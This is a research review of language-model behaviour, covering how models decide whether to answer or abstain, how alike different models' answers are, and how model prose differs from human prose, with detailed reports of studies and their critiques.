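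*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examines how models choose between answering and saying they don't know. The study gave ten assistants, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, including reading questions whose passage did not contain the answer. It compared two scores just before each model began to write: the highest for a token that would begin an answer, and the highest for a token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

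The researchers then traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Removing the components that favour abstaining switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Removing those that favour answering unexpectedly also produced more answers and made the models much worse at separating the two types of question, so these components do more than push the model to answer.

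The study covers questions with no available answer. Recognising that a passage omits a date is different from recognising that one has misremembered it, and the experiments don't show that the same circuit handles both. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on these questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. It can miss an unsupported answer if the model gives the same one every time.

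### What abstention costs

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. When the researchers amplified the components that favour abstaining, the models answered 19.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. But they also declined 41.5% of the answerable ones, up from 32.0%. The two changes were nearly equal, so steering made the models more cautious but no better at recognising which questions they could answer.

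The researchers got better results by reading the circuit's activity than by amplifying it. They trained a small separate network to decide from that activity whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the models declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. The network also improved decisions on two sets of questions that were not in its training data.

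A developer can instead train the model itself to abstain. A common approach is to ask it questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to those. Reinforcement learning can also reward abstention over errors, the same principle as threshold scoring. But other training can undo the benefit. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

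Some methods leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to show its answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes one called conformal abstention, which samples several answers and measures how similar they are. It uses example questions to choose how much disagreement to allow, aiming to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The error rate may exceed that limit if users ask different kinds of question from the examples. Of the 116 works reviewed, only three are mainly about deciding whether to answer, while 48 are about changing the model's internal activity.

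Every method of this sort will withhold some correct answers unless its signal is perfect. Liu gave Qwen3-14B 500 school mathematics problems, and it solved 84.4% of them. Keeping only the half of its answers with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy to 93.2%. This removed 61 of the 78 errors but also 189 of the 422 correct answers, about three for every error removed.

When questions are hard, abstaining can lose far fewer correct answers for each error it avoids. In the OpenAI researchers' test on SimpleQA, declining instead of guessing lost GPT-5-mini about six correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 errors. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining raises GPT-5-mini's score as long as the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of a point. Withholding half of Qwen's mathematics answers raises its score only if the penalty is more than three points.

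## How alike are the answers that different models give?

When a question has many good answers, models from different companies often give the same one. On questions with one-word answers, they agree far more than people do. Longer answers are also alike, but researchers disagree about how much, because they have no accepted way to measure how similar two paragraphs are.

### Fifty answers to every question

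To test models on questions that people really ask, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to separate queries with a single right answer from those with many, which gave them 26,070 open-ended queries. Of these, 58% ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15% ask for ideas.

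For the main experiment, they chose 100 of these queries and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They set the temperature to 1 and used nucleus sampling with a 90% cut-off, which left plenty of room for varied answers. They also asked people whether 100 of the queries were really open-ended. Three people judged each query, and the majority said yes for 89 of them. But the number of reasonable answers differs greatly between queries. In about 35% of the judgements, the query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19% it had fewer than three. One query in the collection asks for another way to say "Fingers crossed that everything goes well", and even a varied group of writers would give some of the same answers to it.

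Each model produced 5,000 answers, far too many to compare by hand, so the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If each list represents an arrow, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

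The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has a length of 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of the 50 answers. In the 25 models they analysed most closely, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Small models repeated themselves less. Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2 averaged above 0.8 on 20% of the queries, compared with 92% for the company's much more capable Qwen-Max. The study did not measure quality, so some of the small model's variety may be incoherence.

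The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The table gives the averages for four models from different companies. The diagonal compares each model with itself.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
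| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Each model's answers are most similar to other answers from the same model. But GPT-4o's answers are almost as similar to DeepSeek-V3's as to an earlier GPT-4o's (0.82). Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

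The answers also stayed similar when the query was reworded. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 queries and collected answers from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and answers to different wordings of the same query averaged 0.78.

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025. In the announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warns of groupthink that could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". Her worry is reasonable, but the experiment used questions without a right answer, so it can't show that models make the same mistakes.

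### Is time a river or a weaver?

In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each gave 50 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the second cluster does not exist. They obtained the answers of 43 open-weight models from Jiang and colleagues and collected new answers from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A flat chart reduces each long list of numbers to two, and for the 43 models this kept less than a fifth of the variation. They therefore had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record what each one compared time to.

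| Time compared to | 43 models from the original study | 15 mostly newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

A column adds up to more than 100% when some of its answers contain several metaphors. In both groups, one comparison dominates and many others appear occasionally. This corrects the original description, but it makes the models look more alike on this question. The variety in the second column comes mostly from 132 answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, and only five of the 15 models wrote such answers. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

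How alike the answers seem also depends on whether one compares their images or the ideas behind them. The newer models repeatedly compared time to a river, but these metaphors made 49 different points about time, for example that no moment can be kept.

The models' metaphors about time are more alike than their metaphors usually are. Schaeffer and colleagues requested metaphors on 11 other topics and had Fable 5 identify, twice, the main idea of each answer in a sample of 100 per topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature.

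### A stricter baseline

A more serious objection is that the similarity of answers to different queries is a poor baseline for the figure of 0.8. That similarity had a median of about 0.11 when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement, which makes 0.8 look very high. But the answers being compared might be, say, an advertisement for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question, including answers written by people, will be more similar than that, because they share a subject, some vocabulary and usually a format.

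Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same query that express different ideas. For example, one answer might call time a river and the other a thief. They found such pairs in the original study's data in two ways. For 15 queries, Fable 5 sorted the answers by main idea. For 50 queries, software grouped the answers by embedding, and the researchers paired answers from different groups.

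| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (sorted by Fable 5) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different groups (sorted by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 may therefore share an idea, or may only address the same question. In the answers that Fable 5 sorted, the similarity score distinguished same-idea pairs from different-idea pairs with an AUROC of about 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

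Some of the original effect remains. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may even be too strict, because it comes entirely from answers written by models. If models share a style that makes their different ideas sound alike, that style raises the baseline too.

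The objection weakens the comparison between models more than it weakens the evidence that each model repeats itself. The lowest between-model average is 0.71, about the same as for two answers with different ideas. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of models and queries, but it suggests that, for some pairs of models, the embeddings show little more than that both answered the question.

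Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models and counted how many models had written the 50 most similar. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinctive answers, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between the two, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers who each answered 50 times.

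The largest gap in the original study is its lack of human answers. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models that favour the metaphor may just reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because a sampling method called min-p had left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues also reject this conclusion. They argue that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and that the original study did not test any change to training. They add that human ratings collected by min-p's own inventors show no sign that it increases variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded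 the prompt in their own tests, the measured variety rose, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the critique appeared. They worded some of the disputed claims more cautiously and acknowledged that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. But they did not cite the critique or add human answers, and they still describe a main cluster of rivers and a secondary one of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not settle the question, and do not claim that models give varied answers.

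### The One-Word Census

Parikh's One-Word Census avoided the problems with embeddings by asking for one-word answers, which software can match exactly. It gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers. Every prompt except "Pick a word" asks for a member of a category.

Each model gets a score for how unusual its answers are among those of the other models. The score is the average surprisal of its answers, measured in bits. For an answer $a$,

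$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

- $n(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer.
- $N$ is the total number of answers the other models gave to the prompt.
- $V$ is the number of different answers that all the models gave.

Each extra bit of surprisal means the answer is half as likely. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have zero probability and infinite surprisal.

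"Pick a word" produced 816 valid answers and 122 different words. The most common was "serendipity", with 372 answers, or 46%. Consider a model that said "serendipity" all eight times. The other models gave 808 answers, of which 364 were "serendipity", so the surprisal is

$$-\log_2 \frac{364 + 1}{808 + 122} = -\log_2 0.392 \approx 1.35 \text{ bits}$$

"Lantern" came up 24 times in all. The same calculation gives it a score of about 5.3 bits for a model that chose it once in eight runs. A word that no other model chose would score about 9.9 bits.

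Averaged over all the prompts, the scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Opus 4.5's typical answer therefore has a probability of about 50% among the other models, and Phi-4's about 2.5%. In 32% of cases, Phi-4 gave an answer that no other model gave. The next most unusual model, Hermes 4 70B, scored 3.68, and most of the leading assistants scored between 1 and 2.

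In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. These answers included the Sahara (99%), oak (95%), hammer (95%), rose (92%) and carrot (92%). In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. Agreement was weakest for virtues, where the top answer, "honesty", made up 23%. The 87 models from major laboratories agreed slightly more than the full set, so small or unusual models did not cause the pattern.

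Many of the models' favourite answers are not simply the most common words, although some, such as Everest for "Name a mountain", are obvious. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text, yet it accounted for only four of 828 vegetable answers. Parikh calculated that a program choosing among the models' answers in proportion to each word's frequency in text would pick the models' favourite 12% of the time on average. The favourite's actual share was 63%.

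Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When asked for a condiment, models usually named ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard; for an inventor, they usually named Edison, and 95% of the other answers were Tesla. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

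The instruction to use one word could have created some of this agreement, so Parikh also ran the prompts without it. Oak still led with 95%, and the most popular colour, flower and fruit kept similar shares. Names were an exception, with the most common painter changing from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when models could write more than one word. The ranking of individual models also changed considerably, so a model's exact place in the census is less informative than the overall concentration of answers.

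Of the 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, some of the most unusual models became conventional. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, which shows that its answers varied because of wide sampling around ordinary preferences. Claude Fable 5 differs from the other models more consistently. It named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer was cheddar.

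### Are newer models more alike?

The census includes at least five releases from each of six model families. In four of these families, later models tend to give more conventional answers. The table shows the average surprisal, in bits, for selected models.

| Family | Early model | Later model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-4o: 1.63 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.1 Pro: 1.34 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
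| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | 4.7: 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | 3 235B: 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Claude followed the same path as far as Opus 4.5 and then partly reversed. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 all scored between 1.67 and 1.98, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. DeepSeek has no clear direction. Its V3.2 is one of the most unusual models in the census, although it comes from the same base model as the much more conventional V3-0324. (Where in training the convergence arises is a separate question.)

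Across the six families, later models conformed slightly more (the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27). But the models in each family also differ in size, and small models may be released at different times from large ones. When Parikh compared models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have become more conventional on these prompts, but not that all new models do.

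In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found a general and statistically significant decline in the variety of models' outputs over three years of releases. They tested the models on the 100 queries from Jiang and colleagues' experiment and on the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object.

This study also measured similarity with embeddings, but the baseline problem is less serious for a trend. Answers to the same question share a subject in every year, so the shared subject can't explain why later answers are more similar. A growing similarity of style could, however, even if the ideas stayed as varied. The result also seems to conflict with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose mostly newer models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original study, though on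 different prompts. The problem clearly persists in newer models, but whether it is getting worse depends on which models and tasks a study includes.

### Are people more varied?

Parikh compared the models' answers with people's in 20 categories. The human answers come from a study published in 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh counted only the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer had a 69% share among models and a 36% share among people.

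Models also neglect answers that many people think of. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it made up only three of the models' 828 answers. Tomato was the first vegetable for 11% of students and 0.2% of models. (The models have a botanical excuse for leaving out tomatoes, but not oranges.)

The two exceptions were occupation and country. "Doctor" made up almost the same share of answers in both groups. Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers can also be concentrated when they share a background.

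Counting all eight answers from each model could exaggerate the difference, because each student gave only one. For 14 categories, Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer, as a single vote. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'. The models' votes were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, and the students' as if among 8.9.

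The comparison between the two groups is imperfect. Making a list is a different task from answering a single question, and small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal. Diamond made up 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but 88% when the prompt used the students' wording, "a precious stone". Parikh used the students' wording for the six categories where the two wordings differed. The 20 categories also lean towards those with an obvious favourite. On the other hand, the students were a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers.

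Emily Wenger, who also worked on the study of three years of releases, and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to models and people in 2025. According to Parikh, they found that the models' responses were far more similar to each other than the people's were. Jiang and colleagues note that models' creative work tends to be alike even when individual pieces score highly.

### Which claims hold under every method?

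Every method supports the claim that models keep giving the same few answers. In the embedding data, answers from the same model exceed the 0.8 threshold much more often than answers with different ideas do. In the labelled metaphors, 90% of the answers from 43 models used a river, so most of those models must have used it repeatedly. In the census, Opus 4.5 averaged only 1.2 different answers in eight runs.

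It is also well established that rival models share many of these favourites in metaphors about time and in one-word answers. Embeddings are consistent with this but can't establish it without a better baseline, so it is uncertain how much the models overlap on longer and more varied requests. Neither the labels nor the census supports the description of two clusters. Whether models appear to be steadily becoming more alike depends on the method used.

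The evidence that models are less varied than people comes from single words and creativity tests. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for the everyday requests that Jiang and colleagues collected. Schaeffer and colleagues consider that comparison the most valuable follow-up experiment, but researchers will have to make sure that the human answers weren't written by a model.

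## What distinguishes the prose of current models from human prose?

Current models usually write denser prose than people do, and they repeat certain constructions, phrases and names far more often. These habits differ between models and change from one generation to the next. Asking for a different style removes some of them but often leaves others or produces new ones. Readers disagree about how much this matters.

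### How researchers establish a habit

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the writer needs to say at that point. Anybody might write "palpable" once, so a single text isn't enough to identify a tic. Researchers therefore collect human and model texts with the same subject and purpose, count how often a word or construction appears in each set, and divide one rate by the other.

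Suppose a construction appears 120 times in 100,000 words of human prose and 360 times in 100,000 words of model prose. The ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 3.7. If the counts were 4 and 12, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from just under 1 to about 9, so there might be no difference. Both intervals are too narrow if most of the uses come from a few texts. Researchers can allow for that by resampling whole texts.

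The choice of human texts also matters. *The Economist* had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its own articles from short summaries, according to a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes. It then compared the models' texts with journalism from CNN and the *New York Times*, in case it had mistaken quirks of its own style for features of human writing in general. Human writing also varies from one passage to the next, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures each gap between model and human against the usual gap between two consecutive human passages.

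### Grammar and vocabulary

Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the grammar of human and model text on a large scale in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and four base and assistant versions of Llama 3. Each model received 500 words of a human text, such as an academic article or a TV script, and wrote the next 500. The researchers then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

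The assistants used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a fighter who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading" his opponent's punches. The assistants also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), summarising the study, adds that the two GPT models used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. A program given only the counted features correctly identified the writer of a text, either a person or one of the six models, 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The Llama assistants were further from human prose than the base models, so much of the style comes from post-training.

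Later work found that model prose is also less varied. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* stories and used a formal grammar of English to classify every construction. The newspaper's writers used a wider range of constructions than any of the models. Assistants such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were less varied than base models from 2023, especially in the types of word they used. Post-training or the more explicit prompt the assistants needed may explain some of that difference, so the comparison doesn't show that being newer makes a model less varied.

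The assistants also wrote fewer names, dates and measurements. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models often removed dates when asked to improve research writing. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models more often avoid stating facts that might be wrong. If so, vaguer prose is partly a side effect of avoiding hallucination.

### Constructions that are hard to read

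By 2026 the complaint had shifted from flowery to compressed prose. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes "Claudish", the terse English of Claude Code and other coding agents, which uses expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on", and for which he built a translator.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. The examples in the table come from models it tested.

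| Construction | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | The next word is difficult to predict |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret the noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject suggests a different kind of verb |
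| Three or more nouns together | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Long distance between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader must remember "cat" until "is" |

The researchers tested nine leading or nearly leading models (four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small versions of Llama and OLMo. The collection contains 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions spent fixing bugs in real software, and 980 persuasive essays. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

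The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine leading models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take living ones. In conversation, most of the models also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that", and put related words farther apart.

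These baselines are weaker than the number of texts suggests. The essays are the only human comparison for rare word sequences and inanimate subjects, and an experienced adult writer might also use more of both than a teenager does. Subtitles are a poor match for a chatbot's advice on renting or buying a home.

A second comparison doesn't require human texts. The researchers translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which kept most of the meaning but replaced the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model had a plainer way to express the same thing. Rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects each became rarer in text from nearly all the leading models. Translation software tends to make any text more conventional, but text from the Llama models and the OLMo base model changed little, so translation alone doesn't explain the result.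 The changes were smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions.

The models differed considerably. Within the OLMo family, the round trip changed more in the assistant's text than in the base model's, and most in the reasoning model's. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, eight of them by a clear margin, so the style is not getting steadily worse.

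Clark and colleagues showed that models use constructions associated with difficulty, but they did not test any readers, so they did not measure how much harder the text is to understand. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring this. It used a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict reading times for 496 human articles and a language model's rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter and were predicted to take slightly less time in total, but more time per word. Their words were longer and less common, yet easier to predict from context. That last result seems to conflict with the rare sequences Clark and colleagues found, although rewriting an article is a very different task from reporting on a bug.

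### Does training for code and mathematics make prose dense?

Clark and colleagues propose that models write densely because much of their recent training rewards correct answers to coding and mathematics problems. A program that checks the answer doesn't test whether a person could follow the explanation. Models also have limited space for their reasoning and output, which may favour wording that conveys more in fewer tokens. Human feedback is a less likely cause, because raters tend to favour longer answers.

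To test part of this idea, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The reward for a sentence was

$$R = c \cdot f - \lambda n$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, $n$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token. The model could choose between equally correct forms, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People use both.

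In some runs, a second penalty, weighted by $\beta$, discouraged the model from departing from its original behaviour. If one form is $\Delta$ tokens shorter, the best strategy under both penalties multiplies the odds of choosing it by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. For a saving of one token, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the odds rise about twelvefold. In runs without the second penalty, only the amount of training limited the shift, and even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time.

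The habit spread to phrases such as "sure (that)", which were not in the training data. Of four unrelated constructions the researchers tested, only the possessive changed ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only when they left out the second penalty.

The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can alter grammar without anyone asking for terse prose. But the researchers imposed that pressure directly, on a model far smaller than the leading ones, and did not train it on code or mathematics. The experiment also doesn't explain the odd verbs and inanimate subjects. The hypothesis is plausible, and the OLMo results fit it, but nobody outside the companies can check how they train their leading models.

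### Stock contrasts

Some of the most conspicuous repetition is in sentences that define something by what it is not. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 language-research papers from 2019 and asked them to write the papers. The prompts did not contain the constructions the researchers counted. The table shows how often these constructions appear per 1,000 words in the original papers and in the models' first drafts. The Claude figures cover 45 of the papers.

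| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

A typical paper by GPT-6 Sol therefore contains about 19 of these contrasts, while the human originals averaged fewer than one. The true gap is probably wider, because the software that finds "X, not Y" often matched unrelated phrases in the older papers. The habit also appears outside research writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used similar corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people did.

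GPT-4o used "rather than" no more than the human authors did, so models began overusing it later than "palpable", which GPT-4o already overused. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a review, its use of "rather than" fell slightly, while its use of another contrast, "X, not Y", rose from 1.23 to 1.77. It is less clear whether models still overuse participial clauses as they did in 2024, because neither Clark and colleagues nor Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated Reinhart's counts on newer models.

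Models also repeat ordinary phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one, though these raw counts are comparable only if the collections are of similar size. Many people complain about lists of three, stock openings and neat closing lines, but there is less evidence that these distinguish model prose from human prose. People use them too, so counts from model texts should be compared with counts from matched human texts.

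### Characters called Elara

Names are easier to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each including five given images or words. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

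Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$, and $N$ is the total number of named characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the result is 12/90, or about 13%. With no special instructions, the models averaged 7.3%. A typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

Elara, Elias and Leo were among the models' five most common character names in all four languages. The names' popularity among parents doesn't explain this, because the models' top five overlapped with the civil registry's only in French, and only on Leo. The models gave that name to 16.6% of their characters, while French parents gave it to 0.7% of babies. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, so these percentages may not apply to leading models.

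### Asking for another style

These habits don't seem to reflect only default prompts, because they persist when models continue a different kind of text. According to Reinhart's notes, *llm style*, the models in the *PNAS* study kept their dense, academic style even when continuing fiction or TV scripts.

Asking a model to preserve a writer's style also has limited effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked to make minimal edits to essays still reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%, which meant less first-person argument from experience. They increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

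Imitating a particular person is even harder. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six models to write reviews in the style of individual reviewers. On a two-dimensional chart, each model's reviews formed their own cluster. Such charts can exaggerate how separate groups are, as the dispute over metaphors for time showed. But an earlier test of 12 models also found them poor at imitating authors from instructions.

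In the story experiment, a vague instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition, which rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Giving each model a list of its 20 most-used names to avoid did reduce repetition, but the models began to repeat other names. Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, named 78 of them Zorvath. The share of English names that appear in the US registry also fell from 52% to 20%, because models began to invent names.

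### What blind readers prefer

Readers trained in writing dislike prose from prompted models much more than other readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert human writers with models' attempts at the same style. The judges were 28 readers trained in creative-writing master's programmes and 516 other college-educated readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts by odds of about six to one for style and eight to one for quality. The other readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the models on quality, choosing the models' excerpts 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

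Taste therefore matters, but the trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, while agreement among the others was barely above chance. The preference in the paper's title is for models that had been trained further on books, which suggests that training can change a model's style in ways that prompting does not.

Individual taste also affects which habits people notice. Zamaraeva and one of her co-authors labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in real papers without knowing where each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but in a sample from 2026, one was annoyed by 11.5% of uses and the other by 8.3%. In that sample, 116 uses annoyed at least one of them, but only 13 annoyed both. Uses that disclaimed a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", were especially irritating. Both annotators had expected to dislike the newer papers,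 and hiding the sources can't fully remove that bias.

Small annoyances add up over a long text. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses has a $1 - 0.885^6$, or 52%, chance of annoying them at least once. A reader who sees only a short passage will usually miss the problem, just as someone who reads a single story has no reason to object to the name Elara. In the story experiment, three readers compared pairs of stories, some of which took their names from a system that rejected overused ones. The readers found those names more natural than the model's usual choices in six of the eight comparisons that produced a majority, too few to rule out chance.

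The ratings that developers use in preference training have the same weakness. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters tended to favour answers containing these contrasts. They suspect that raters reward the construction because they compare one pair of answers at a time and so don't notice how tiresome it becomes with repetition.

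## Why do models converge on the same answers, and can it be undone?

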